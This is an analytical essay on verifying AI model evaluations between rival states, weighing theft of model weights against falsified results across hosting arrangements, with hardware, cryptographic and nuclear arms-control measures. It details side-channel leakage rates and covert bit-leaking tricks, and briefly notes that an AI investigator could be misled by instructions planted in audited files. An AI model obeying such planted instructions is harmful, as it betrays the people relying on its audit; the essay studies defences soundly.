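*Calling Out Cheaters* addresses a version of this problem in cryptography. Under the basic covert model, an honest party that catches a cheat can't convince a judge. The paper adds a certificate that the honest party can publish without revealing its secrets, and that a dishonest party can't forge to frame someone else. In an evaluation, B's signature on every recorded answer would partly serve this purpose, because B couldn't later deny what it had reported. The judge would still need a reason to trust a rerun that contradicts B's answer.

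A mathematical proof of the computation could supply one. *Seal, Then Sample* reports that computing and partly proving one inference of Llama-2-70B took about 13.9 hours, after a one-time setup of 5.4 hours. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and didn't require the weights. At that speed, A would need about 29 days on one machine to prove 50 answers, but wouldn't have to send the weights anywhere. That is a long time when a model's lead lasts three months. The parties would also have to plan for this in advance, because the method works on a version of the model converted to whole numbers, and the proof would be little evidence about a test that used a different version.

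Rechecking also fails if the host controls both runs. A host that can forge one attestation can probably forge another from a second machine, and then every recheck will agree with the false record, however many answers B samples. The second run has to be on hardware that the host can't alter, so the weights have to go there too, unless the owner relies on proofs.

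## Choose countermeasures and settle where they conflict

Sending the weights to a second machine makes a false result easier to catch, but it also gives a thief another place to steal them from. Many countermeasures have side effects like this, so it matters which ones a designer chooses first. It makes sense to first settle where the weights will go, then secure the room, then decide what may enter and leave it, and then choose the hardware and the method of checking.

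| Measure | Acts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights off a rival's machines | Copying | The owner runs the site and can falsify the result |
| Let the owner hold the key | Copying | Theft of the key after release |
| Guard and inspect the room | Both | Leaks too small for the sensors |
| Wipe the memory and verify the wipe | Copying | Copies that left before the wipe |
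| Release as little output as possible | Copying | Theft by a host that opens the machine |
| Commit to weights, questions and answers | Falsification | An unfair test with honest records |
| Choose the hardware at random | Both | Tampering after the choice |
| Compute the result on several machines | Falsification | More machines that hold the weights |

### Keep the weights and the key with their owner

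The simplest way to keep the weights from B is to let A host the evaluation of its own model. B can then reduce its doubts about the result by bringing its own computers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state can more easily secure hardware it owns and operates, because it can buy from suppliers it trusts and compare devices from different suppliers.

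If the weights have to go to another state's building, A should hold the key until the attestation passes and try to limit what a stolen key could open. A's staff could bring the encrypted file on a drive and take the drive home afterwards, so that the host has nothing to decrypt later. This works only if guards stop the host from recording the file as it loads. A could also agree to only a few key releases a year, since each one gives the host another chance to steal a key.

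Cankaya takes a stricter position in the working paper on low-trust verification, arguing that the owner's confidential data should not leave the owner's facility even in encrypted form.

### Guard and inspect the room

Most of the other measures depend on a guarded room, because a host that can open a machine unobserved can undo them. Guards can stop somebody from fitting an interposer, but a machine can still leak data out of the room. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), published by MIRI, as was Cankaya's paper, surveys the possible routes, including radio, sound, power cables and cooling water. In one experiment it cites, ordinary memory modules sent 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete. In another, sound carried about 17 million bits per second through 6 centimetres of steel.

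The proposed defence is a metal enclosure, radio jamming inside it, and sensors that listen for signals that shouldn't be there. If a channel has a bandwidth of *W* hertz, a signal of power *S* and noise of power *N*, its maximum data rate is

*r* = *W* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

Limiting a channel 1 gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second requires noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion. Signals on power cables are harder to block, because a filter that lets the mains current through also lets through other low-frequency signals.

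MIRI estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% of the price of the cluster they protect, not counting the guards' wages. The estimate comes from a three-week study, and nobody has built the complete defence. MIRI is also unsure whether taking sample machines apart would favour the inspectors or a state that hides devices in them.

The study's standard allows leaks of a few thousand bits per second. Like a limit on outgoing data, it would make stealing a large model take years but wouldn't prevent the theft of a cryptographic key. The standard may be good enough for a large data centre, but it is too loose for a room where a rival's devices handle the weights. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter in such a room. The room might hold only three racks of equipment, though, which makes much stricter guarding affordable.

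### Wipe the memory and check that it is empty

After an evaluation, the owner will want evidence that no weights remain in the machine. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of one method. The machine fills its memory with numbers the owner can predict, and the owner then asks for the contents of random locations. If the answers are correct and arrive quickly, the memory must be full of those numbers, with no room for anything else.

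The owner doesn't have to send terabytes of numbers. It sends a short seed, from which the machine computes a label λ for each location *n*:

λ(*n*) = H(*n*, λ(*p*₁), …, λ(*p*ₖ)),

where H is a hash function and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are locations whose labels the machine has already computed. A cheating host might keep the weights and recompute labels only when the owner asks for them, so recomputing has to take longer than the deadline allows. Amodo measured 40.9 million hashes per second on its test processor, which leaves time for 40,900 hashes before a deadline of one millisecond. Recomputing a label takes at least 65,536.

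That margin is only a factor of 1.6, so a hidden chip that hashed twice as fast would defeat the test. A millisecond is also long enough to fetch a label from another machine, since Cankaya puts a round trip between neighbouring servers at one or two millionths of a second. Somebody therefore has to disconnect the machine from everything except the checker before the wipe begins.

Amodo ran its tests on NVIDIA H200 hardware and scaled the results to a tray of the newer GB200. It estimates that the tray would take 43 minutes without disks and more than 24 hours with them, because disks slow down once their fast cache is full. The parties could avoid the longer wait by using machines without disks.

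Amodo expects that less than 1 gibibyte of memory would be impossible to wipe. One gibibyte is about a thousandth of the size of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, but it can hold 33 million 256-bit keys. Wiping is therefore useful for clearing weights from a machine between evaluations, or before B takes a computer home from A's building. It doesn't reliably remove a key, and it can't show that nobody copied the weights before the wipe.

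### Limit the output and commit to the inputs

The fewer possible results an evaluation can give, the less information anyone can hide in them. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that reads private files inside an enclave and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most log₂4 = 2 bits, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. Rowstron concludes that the outsider can't extract a 256-bit key. That is true of one 40-question session, but four such sessions could reveal 320 bits, so the limit on questions has to cover all sessions together.

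By the same arithmetic, a score out of 500 carries about 9 bits and a pass or fail carries 1 bit. The time at which a result appears can carry more. Rowstron suggests a fixed delay, such as 20 minutes per answer, but did not build it into the prototype. These limits restrict how much the recipient of the result can learn, but they don't stop a host from reading the memory directly.

Commitments guard against falsification because they fix the weights, questions and answers before anyone knows which answers the checker will sample. A hash alone doesn't hide a short answer, such as a multiple-choice letter, because anyone can hash the letters A to D and see which one matches the commitment. The program should therefore add a secret random value to each answer before hashing it.

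A and B can choose the sample with a coin-flip protocol. Each commits to a random number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can steer the outcome through its choice of number. A state could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the outcome, so the agreement should count a refusal as a failed check.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use the same protocol in a device that hashes all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The owner keeps the data and the other state receives only hashes. Neither state has to trust the other's chips, because simple glass splitters copy the light in the fibres so both can check the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months,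 plus a smaller amount for parts. The complete device still needs testing.

### The Los Alamos procedure for nuclear equipment

Inspectors in nuclear arms control have a similar problem because they want to confirm that a container holds a warhead without learning how the warhead works. A measuring device can analyse the secret radiation data and show only a red or green light. The host worries that the device will leak the data, and the inspectors worry that the light is false. Each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private, but they can't both be last if there is only one device.

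MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way round this at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. It has six steps:

1. Both sides develop the device together and keep identical reference copies. Neither may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand.
2. The host examines several finished copies in private and certifies that they don't leak. It then keeps them under its control.
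3. The inspectors randomly choose one copy to use and at least one to take home. Any others stay on site as spares, under a joint seal.
4. The inspectors examine the copies they took home for as long as they like, and can take them apart.
5. Both sides test the chosen device at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

The host is always the last to examine the device in private, but it doesn't know in advance which copies the inspectors will take to their laboratory. In an AI evaluation hosted by the model's owner, the device would be the server that runs the test. A would check that the servers can't pass its weights to B, and B would choose which server to use and which to take home.

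Suppose there are *n* servers, A has tampered with *t* of them, and B takes *k* home. If B's laboratory always recognises tampering, the chance that A gets away with using an altered server is

*P* = (*t*/*n*) × C(*n* − *t*, *k*) / C(*n* − 1, *k*),

where C(*x*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* servers from *x*. With ten servers and three taken home, A does best by altering two. It then has a 13% chance of success, and a 53% chance that B finds an altered server. If B takes only one server home, A's best chance rises to 28%.

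The laboratory won't always recognise tampering. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing how trace materials were distributed in its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. Even an electron microscope can hardly detect this. If the chip maker had altered every chip the same way, choosing chips at random wouldn't help either.

Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns that tests at the site won't find a "hidden switch" that makes the equipment behave correctly during tests and misbehave in use. Tolk, who worked at Sandia, another American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommends buying parts anonymously so that an adversary can't prepare them in advance. He also suggests buying enough critical chips for the whole inspection programme at once, from a single batch if possible.

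B also has to guard the server after it is chosen, because an interposer fitted a day later would defeat the procedure. In an earlier paper, *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues say that random selection moves the problem of checking the equipment to another time and place rather than solving it. B can examine a server thoroughly at home, but the findings apply to the one in A's building only if B knows that nobody has touched that one since the choice.

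The Los Alamos researchers give no cost estimate. MacArthur and colleagues say random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and its practical details are poorly understood. When they wrote, joint development had been only partly demonstrated, and they knew of no full study of the tests a host could allow on site. Functional testing should be easier for AI. A realistic test of a nuclear device needs kilograms of the host's weapons material, whereas B could test a server with an open-weight model whose score it already knows.

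### Three computers that have to agree

Cankaya doesn't expect rival states to find a chip that both trust, and proposes that each bring a computer it trusts and that they compare the results. They do this in a guarded room in the model owner's building, cut off from the outside except for a few monitored links. It holds at least three small clusters of computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. The clusters use separately sourced hardware and different software, so that no single flaw affects all of them.

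Cankaya designed the room to audit samples of a data centre's ordinary work, but it can run any program that the parties load, including an evaluation. That would work as follows:

1. A supplies the weights, and B sends its questions through a link that carries data only inwards. Splitters deliver the same inputs to every cluster.
2. Each cluster checks the inputs against the hashes that the parties committed to earlier.
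3. Each cluster runs the test and reaches its own verdict.
4. The clusters compare verdicts. Nothing leaves the room unless they all agree.
5. A's equipment converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back again, and changes its timing, which removes anything hidden in the light or the timing. Both states receive a copy of what comes out, so B can see that A hasn't changed the verdict.

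A computer simple enough to secure would be too slow to run a large model, so each party splits its cluster in two. A small trusted computer sends the inputs to a fast AI machine, which the party doesn't have to trust, and compares that machine's answer with the recorded one. The fast machine never receives the recorded answer, so it can't repeat it. A first run has no recorded answers to hide, so the protection comes from comparing the parties' clusters.

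To falsify a result, A would have to make B's cluster and the third party's cluster give the same false verdict, in a room that B's guards are watching. To steal the weights, B would have to get them out of its cluster without the guards, the sensors or A's copy of the output revealing the theft. The arrangement does put A's weights on a machine that B supplied, although the machine stays in A's building.

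B's questions are less well protected. They go to A's cluster too, and A can watch the incoming link to make sure no data flows out through it. B should therefore assume that A has seen the questions by the end of the test, and write new ones for the next model.

Cankaya's target is for a complete verification system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. An evaluation room would need at least three sets of machines, and running a model on different kinds of chip could be expensive. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues thought that emulating AI chips costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real ones, while Cankaya allows for a factor of at least ten. These figures may measure different things, because Cankaya's program imitates only the rounding, but the difference should be resolved before anyone budgets for such a room.

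Nobody is known to have built the whole design. The closest precedent Cankaya found is TrustGuard, in which a small, simple device rechecks a processor's work before letting any output through. TrustGuard's researchers simulated it and built a prototype, but it relies on a single trusted device instead of three that treat each other as untrusted. Cankaya leaves open how to install the clusters, how to power them safely and which device should feed in the data. Baker and colleagues also list small, jointly secured clusters among the things still to be built.

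The design also needs adversarial testing. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds verification equipment and another attacks it. It cites an assessment by Amodo that ranks such testing among the least developed parts of the field.

### A second site is a second place to steal from

Rechecking five answers exposes the weights as much as rechecking 500, because the machine needs the whole model either way. A second site therefore adds to the risk of theft even if it rechecks very little.

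The best compromise is to put the second machine in the same room as the first, since a computer that the host can't alter doesn't have to be in another country. In Cankaya's design, B's cluster can do the recheck inside A's building, so the owner has only one room to defend. However, a failure of the guards would then compromise both the original result and the recheck.

Cankaya hasn't settled whether every monitored data centre should have such a room or several should share one. Separate rooms keep the data on site, but each is another place it could leak from. If the states test only a few models a year, one room in each state might be enough, and each state's models could stay in that state.

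A third party could run the checks instead. Baker and colleagues think a model owner may find it easier to trust a third party than a rival. But a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. The weights would still need somewhere to run, so the third party should also work in the owner's building.

### Fuller records help checkers and leak more

A checker who has every answer can find errors that don't show in a single score. But the complete record of a biological weapons test would contain B's questions and possibly the dangerous instructions the agreement is meant to control.

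The parties can keep the answers in the guarded room and still give B a way to detect changes to them. The program hashes each answer and sends B only the hashes, which total 16,000 bytes for 500 answers. When B asks for a recheck, the clusters open the chosen answers inside the room and report only whether they match.

Someone has to keep the answers in the meantime. In the data-centre design of Cankaya and colleagues, the owner stores its own plaintext, but in an evaluation this would also give A a copy of B's questions. In Rowstron's design, both sides receive the full log, but only the audited party can decrypt it. B could then show that the log existed, but couldn't open it without A's help. The states would do better to encrypt the record with two keys, one held by each, and store it in the room under a joint seal. Either state could still block a recheck by withholding its key, so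 the agreement should treat a refusal as a failure by that state.

The parties also have to decide how much an investigator may learn when something looks wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a range from a single yes or no to unlimited intermediate results, with a fixed allowance of extra information in between. Because a human investigator can't forget the answers after reading them, the parties could instead let an AI investigator read everything inside the room and then wipe its memory. But the party under investigation could mislead the AI by putting instructions in the files, a weakness Rowstron acknowledges.

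### Hardware that has held secrets can't go to the other side

B may want to take a server apart after a surprising result, but A won't let B take it home if it has held A's weights. Tolk gives the same rule for nuclear equipment, where inspectors can't take a system away for testing once it has measured a sensitive item. Wiping the server helps, but A can't be sure that the remaining gibibyte contains nothing important.

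The Los Alamos procedure avoids most of this conflict because B takes its copies home before any weights arrive. In case doubts arise later, the parties can design the server so that B can inspect as much of it as possible. MacArthur and colleagues recommend equipment that holds no sensitive data when it is switched off. For AI, this means a server without disks, whose main memory loses its contents without power, although some firmware chips would still keep data.

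Dividing equipment into smaller parts also helps. MacArthur and colleagues suggest building nuclear detectors from modules, so that inspectors can take one module instead of the whole system. The parties could divide a server into parts that store data and parts that don't. Memory modules and processors would stay in the room for joint examination, while cables, power supplies and cases could go to B's laboratory after a check for hidden storage. Cankaya wants the optical splitters to be replaceable during operation, so that either state can send one to a laboratory at very short notice.

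The problem is smaller when B hosts and A suspects theft. The weights in the server belong to A, so A reveals no secrets by taking the server home to look for signs of an interposer. B would give up only its test questions and scoring code, which it could replace. When B hosts, the agreement should therefore give A the right to take the server after the run. Guards would have to watch the server until then, or B could remove the interposer or substitute another server.

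### A deliberate disagreement can leak one bit

If the three clusters release a verdict only when they agree, B can use disagreement as a signal. It could program its cluster to give a wrong verdict whenever a particular bit in A's weights is 1. B would then know that the bit is 0 if the room releases a verdict and probably 1 if it doesn't.

This problem also arises in dual execution, a cryptographic method in which two parties run a joint computation twice with roles reversed and release the answer only if the two results match. *Decentralized Certificate Authorities* (2017) allows one bit to leak in return for a much faster protocol. *McFIL* (2023) points out that a cheater can learn another bit each time the computation runs.

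One bit is a tiny part of a model of several trillion bits, but it could answer a yes-or-no question about the model, and 256 bits would be enough for a cryptographic key. Cankaya therefore proposes that the states agree on how many such faults to tolerate before they investigate. The runs can still leak more bits than the number of faults allowed, because the choice of which runs fail also carries information. If the states allow up to two faults in 40 runs, there are 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 possible patterns of zero, one or two faults, which can carry just under 10 bits. With no limit, the same runs could carry 40 bits.

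The clusters should also compare their verdicts only once, at a fixed time. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a faked hardware failure can carry about 13 bits if the cheater can choose which of 8,000 tokens to stop at. If the clusters compared each answer, a single evaluation would give B 500 chances to send a signal. A single comparison at the end gives investigators less information, but they can examine the stored answers inside the room.

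Unanimity also lets A block a failing result, because A's cluster can report a pass and the room will then release nothing. Letting two of the three clusters decide would remove this veto, and it would also remove B's signal if the room didn't reveal who had disagreed. But B and the third party could then publish a false fail together.

The states could require unanimity at first, repeat the test once if they disagree, and let the majority decide the second time. A deliberate fault would then leak at most one bit of A's information and delay the verdict by one run, but a single state could no longer block the verdict. A should accept this only if it is confident that the third party won't side with B.

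## Decide which threat governs under each hosting arrangement

Some measures that make a result more believable also expose the weights, so a designer sometimes has to prioritize one threat. One can argue for putting copying first, putting falsification first, or focusing on the hardware break that makes both possible.

### The case for copying

If the host copies a state's weights, that state can't undo the copying and may never learn of it, whereas the parties can correct a false result once somebody reruns the test.

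Theft would also leave a leading state worse off if the agreement failed. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might not need international cooperation, at least in the short term, if it kept its lead through export controls on AI chips and very strong security around its weights. Letting a Chinese host handle those weights would put that fallback at risk.

The host may end the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a host can always seize a site on its territory by force, even if another state guards it like an embassy. A host that had failed to steal the key in secret could leave the agreement and take the machine while the weights were still in it.

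A state that anticipates these threats may refuse to join. *If you can't trust then verify*, a commentary on Cankaya's design, assumes that nobody wants to risk the theft of their models or data. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, the kind that required intrusive verification.

But the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom did sign that treaty. Fear of inspection can narrow an agreement without preventing it, and states might join an AI agreement while leaving out their best models. Suspicion doesn't rule out talks either. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the two countries had agreed to continue their safety talks despite accusations of AI theft. (An alert system puts nobody's weights at risk, so this is weak evidence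 about evaluations.)

A, the model owner, can keep its weights at home so that the host has nothing to steal. But B, the evaluating state, still doesn't know whether to believe the score. Someone who worried only about copying would have no reason to improve this arrangement.

 

The size of the weights is less reassuring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), citing earlier work on securing weights, notes that terabytes of data may be harder to copy unnoticed than smaller digital assets. That helps a company watching its own network, but if B hosts, it already has the encrypted file and needs only the key.

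### The case for falsification

States would run these evaluations to find out whether a model complies with the agreement. If B can't trust the score, A has taken a risk for nothing. If B believes a false pass, it may be worse off than with no test, because it may relax its own precautions.

A result can also be believable without A giving up its secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong favours replicable third-party tests and adds that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights. When A hosts the test of its own model, as Google did in the Gemini pilot, the host has no reason to steal anything except the questions, so on this view theft of A's secrets should not be the designer's main worry.

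This argument depends on A, the model's owner, hosting the evaluation. But the main reason to choose A as host is the fear that the weights will be copied, so that fear has already determined where the evaluation takes place.

Copying also becomes a threat again once B tries to make the result believable. B won't trust A's computers, so it will want to bring its own. A's weights then run on a machine that B supplied and may have built to leak them.

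### The case for the shared hardware break

One extracted attestation key lets a host copy the weights or falsify the result, so it seems sensible to deal with the hardware first. A security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every hardware security module they had obtained (these are chips, or parts of chips, that exist only to protect secrets). Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave technologies and related security hardware. Baker and colleagues conclude that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust.

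They also reason that a violator will attack whichever check is least likely to catch it, so a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest check. If key release, the score and the recheck all depend on attestations from the same kind of chip, breaking that chip defeats all three.

No fix is coming for the enclave flaw in existing chips, so the parties need safeguards that don't rely on the enclave. Keeping the weights in A's building protects them from B, and rerunning the test on hardware that A can't alter protects the result. These measures conflict when that hardware belongs to B, because B could then copy the weights. In that case the designer still has to choose which to guard against, copying or falsification.

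How much the break matters also depends on the model. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers existing enclaves probably good enough for commercial models, but not for state secrets that the United States or China is determined to steal. This distinction is hard to apply to the models an agreement would cover. An unreleased model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon is a commercial product to its developer, but a government might well treat it as a state secret.

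### Unequal confidence at Los Alamos

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar choice of priorities. MacArthur and colleagues write that, at first glance, the state hosting an inspection of its warhead needs "total confidence" that the measuring equipment won't leak secrets, while the monitoring state needs only "appropriate" confidence in the result. If so, protecting secrets would take priority whenever the two goals conflict.

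They give two reasons why it doesn't. First, most such agreements are reciprocal, so the host knows it will be the monitor at a later visit and has less reason to exploit its position. Second, each side can veto the equipment. A barrier that hides everything about the warhead also hides whatever would confirm the host's declaration, and the monitor can refuse such a barrier.

The veto applies equally well to AI. It means that a designer can't simply add up the two states' expected losses and choose the arrangement with the lowest total, because A bears the loss of the weights and B bears most of the harm from a false pass. Let *c* be the chance that somebody copies the weights during the life of the agreement, *W* what A would lose, *f* the chance that other states believe a false fail, *P* the penalty that follows, and *G* what A gains from the agreement. A should join only if

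*cW* + *fP* ≤ *G*.

B has a condition of its own. If *m* is the chance that it believes a false pass, *H* the harm and *J* its gain from the agreement, B should join only if

*mH* ≤ *J*.

Suppose A gains 20 units from the agreement and would lose 100 if its weights leaked. Ignoring false fails, it can accept at most a 20% chance of theft. Over ten independent evaluations, that allows a chance of about 2.2% per evaluation. Nobody can currently show that the risk in a rival's building is that low.

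Now suppose B also gains 20 and would lose 100 by believing a false pass. If B receives only a signed score and A has an attestation key, A can fake a pass at will, so B should refuse. If rechecks catch 94% of false passes, B's expected loss is at most 6, which is less than its gain, so B can join.

Reciprocity helps less with AI. A state can retaliate only for a theft it knows about, so the prospect of swapping roles will deter a host from falsifying results more than from copying weights. The exchange may also be uneven, because a Chinese host would usually gain more from copying than an American host would.

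MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both states are committed to the agreement and explicitly exclude cases where one isn't, so their argument doesn't cover a host that plans to take the weights and leave the agreement.

### Where the nuclear analogy turns over

The owner of a warhead controls the building where it is inspected, but A doesn't control the building when B hosts a test of A's model. The design principles that MacArthur and colleagues list for nuclear equipment show how much this changes. Ten of their 14 principles, including simplicity and complete documentation, serve both sides. Two mainly serve the host by requiring that a fault not release secrets and that the equipment hold none when it is off. The other two, seals that show tampering and protection from unauthorised access, mainly serve the monitor, which can hardly keep watch over equipment in somebody else's building.

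When B hosts, A needs all four because A both owns the secret, like the nuclear host, and is a visitor, like the nuclear monitor. This is like the United States shipping a warhead to Russia and relying on a sealed box to stop Russian scientists from studying it. The United States would at least notice if the warhead didn't come back, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

The Los Alamos argument therefore supports owner hosting, where the state that needs total confidence in secrecy also controls the site. It does not show that a state's weights would stay secret if sent to a rival.

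### What current proposals assume

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into claims that they can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and considers how to advance research on verification that both countries would trust. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues expect that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

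Three reports from 2024 and 2025 conclude that an enclave chip alone can't be trusted against a state, but they differ about hosting. Harack and colleagues are the most hopeful, and call existing enclave features extremely useful for verification. But they warn that a state with physical access might steal data or add code that changes how the system behaves, so they want both states to inspect the hardware and monitor it continuously.

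In their scheme, A does its ordinary AI work at home, on machines that produce cryptographic commitments. A later reveals the real data inside a neutral data centre, which runs B's tests and then deletes the data. A third state or an international institution would control this data centre, and both A and B would verify and monitor it. If the test evaluates the model, A's weights have to leave A's territory.

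Harack and colleagues think construction of such a data centre could plausibly start immediately. However, they acknowledge security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and they consider whether it can work a major open question for AI verification.

Baker and colleagues describe a separate "trusted cluster" whose security the two states divide between them. B supplies, guards and operates the chips. A controls what leaves by blocking stray wires and radio signals, supervising the operators and checking them for storage devices on their way out. Only a small amount of information, such as a verdict, may leave. If A knows which tests B will run, it can also predict part of the output and look for anything extra.

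Scher and Thiergart rely more on access. They think physical inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, and they call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Most of the approaches they survey would need years of development.

Harack and colleagues observe that putting hardware in one state's territory makes the other state worry about both theft and manipulation, and that these concerns are "not necessarily equal in gravity". If A has to show that a secret military model obeys fairly generic rules, A has much more to lose than B. If B's tests are also costly and sensitive, both sides have a lot to lose.

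### The four arrangements compared

| Who hosts | Who could copy the weights | Who could falsify the result | Which threat should decide the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model owner (A) | B, through equipment that it brings in or takes home | A, most likely with a false pass | Falsification, within limits on B's equipment |
| The rival evaluating state (B) | B, as host | B, most likely with a false fail | Copying, which will usually rule this arrangement out |
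| A third state (C) | C, as host, or a state that C helps | C, in either direction, perhaps under pressure | Copying for the choice of C, then falsification |
| Joint custody | B, through its own computers, or whichever state seizes the site | Any state that gets past the other's guards | Copying for the choice of territory, then falsification |

Under owner hosting, B's equipment could leak A's weights, because B can spend years preparing a computer for A's building and A can't examine every layer of its chips. But stealing the weights is much harder for B than it would be as host. A's encrypted file never leaves A's building, so a leaked key gives B nothing to decrypt. B would have to get the weights themselves out, which could take centuries over a slow enough link. Limits on outgoing data therefore work well in A's building, though they hardly hinder a thief in B's. They work only if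 A never lets B take home a machine that might still hold the weights.

If B hosts, only the enclave and whatever guards B admits protect A's model weights from being copied. A should agree only if it could accept B having a copy.

Hosting the evaluation in a third state makes a false result less likely but doesn't remove the risk of theft. Harack and colleagues consider a neutral state one of the best places for verification. They think hosting would give that state little power apart from the secrets on its machines, and using several sites in different countries would stop any one host from threatening a shutdown to win concessions. For A, the secrets are the main problem. A third state with no AI programme has less use for the weights, but it could still pass them to B.

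Harack and colleagues suggest that A and B might each keep the right to wipe or destroy every device that can hold data in a neutral data centre. This would protect A if C tried to seize the machines, but not if C had already copied the weights. It would also let either state destroy the record of an unwelcome result, so the agreement should treat an unexplained wipe the same way as a refusal to allow a recheck.

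Under joint custody, it matters a lot whose territory the site is in, because the guards' agreement may not survive the end of the treaty. A seizure in A's territory gives A only its own weights and B's questions, while a seizure in B's territory could give B A's model.

### Copying chooses the site, falsification shapes the test

The comparison suggests first choosing where the weights may run based on the threat of copying, then designing the rest of the protocol around the threat of falsification. One way to test this rule is to reverse the order.

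Suppose the designer starts by guarding against falsification. B fears a false pass and trusts its own machines most, so the obvious site is B's building. The designer then has to protect A's weights there, and no available measure does that well. Guards help only if B admits them, limits on outgoing data don't stop someone who already has the encrypted file from taking the key, and nobody can recall a copy, so A vetoes the arrangement.

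If the parties start with the threat of copying, they keep A's weights in A's building. B then has to worry about a false pass, but it has several good ways to reduce that risk. A can commit to its weights before the questions arrive, the parties can recheck random answers, and B can do the rechecking on its own computer. They can also measure how well the checks work by planting false answers and counting how many they catch. No comparable experiment would show that a determined state can't steal a key from its own building.

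Copying comes first because only the choice of site protects strongly against it, while the parties can reduce falsification at almost any site if they can rerun the test on hardware the host doesn't control. This order doesn't depend on copying being worse than a false result.

The rule needs one amendment, because the risk of copying still limits the protocol after the parties have chosen the site. Several of the checks against falsification give B's equipment access to the weights or let information out. A should therefore be able to veto any check that creates a new way for the weights to leave. Within those limits, B should have the stronger say over how the test runs, because B has to believe the result. Baker and colleagues' trusted cluster divides control in much this way, with A in charge of what leaves and B of the computing.

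### What would overturn the rule

The risk of copying should not determine the site if the weights are worth little to the host. With an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, B can download the weights and test them at home without an enclave or A's permission. B still has to find out whether A runs the same version in its data centres.

A model that trails the best open-weight ones is a similar case. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of theft in each of ten evaluations adds up to about 40%. That risk is too high if A would lose 100 units from a theft, but if A would lose only 30, its expected loss is 12 against a gain of 20. A could then let B host, which would remove most of B's worry about a false pass. An agreement between the United States and China might sensibly use different sites for different models, although the state with the more valuable models would have to insist on the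 stricter treatment.

Severe penalties could overturn the rule in another way. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to a violation, from sanctions and export controls to cyber or military attacks. Suppose that A's weights are already public, so it has nothing to lose from copying, but it would lose 300 units if it failed a test. Even a 10% chance of a false fail gives an expected loss of 30, more than the 20 it gains from the agreement. A would therefore refuse to let B host an official test. B would be just as wary of letting A host, because A would have a strong reason to fake a pass. The threat of falsification would then determine where the test is held, and the parties would probably need joint custody or a third state.

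The parties can avoid some of this by making the penalty depend on more than one verdict. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps: ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive checks, pause some computing, and impose partial penalties. If a failed evaluation led only to a second test under closer supervision, a false fail would harm A much less, and the risk of copying would again be the main reason to keep the weights at home.

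A very strict agreement could make both threats worse. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs and curbing dangerous research. If those limits held, open-weight models would probably catch up more slowly, so a stolen model would keep its value for longer. A false pass would also do more harm, because it could hide the kind of model that the agreement exists to prevent. Both states would then need strong protection against both threats, and the parties might have to build the guarded room before they signed.

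Owner hosting also fails if A won't let in B's guards and computers. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit verification before technical ones do. B has little reason to believe a signature produced in A's building without foreign equipment or inspectors. The remaining choices would be a neutral site, where the risk of theft is greater, or an agreement that doesn't depend on evaluations.

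Finally, B's questions may be more dangerous to reveal than A's weights. Harack points out that testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons may itself require such knowledge. If B's questions revealed something A's scientists didn't know, B would have as much reason to keep them out of A's site as A has to keep its weights out of B's. B could write less revealing questions and accept a less precise test. If it can't, no site in either country will satisfy both states, and they would need a third state that both trust with their secrets.
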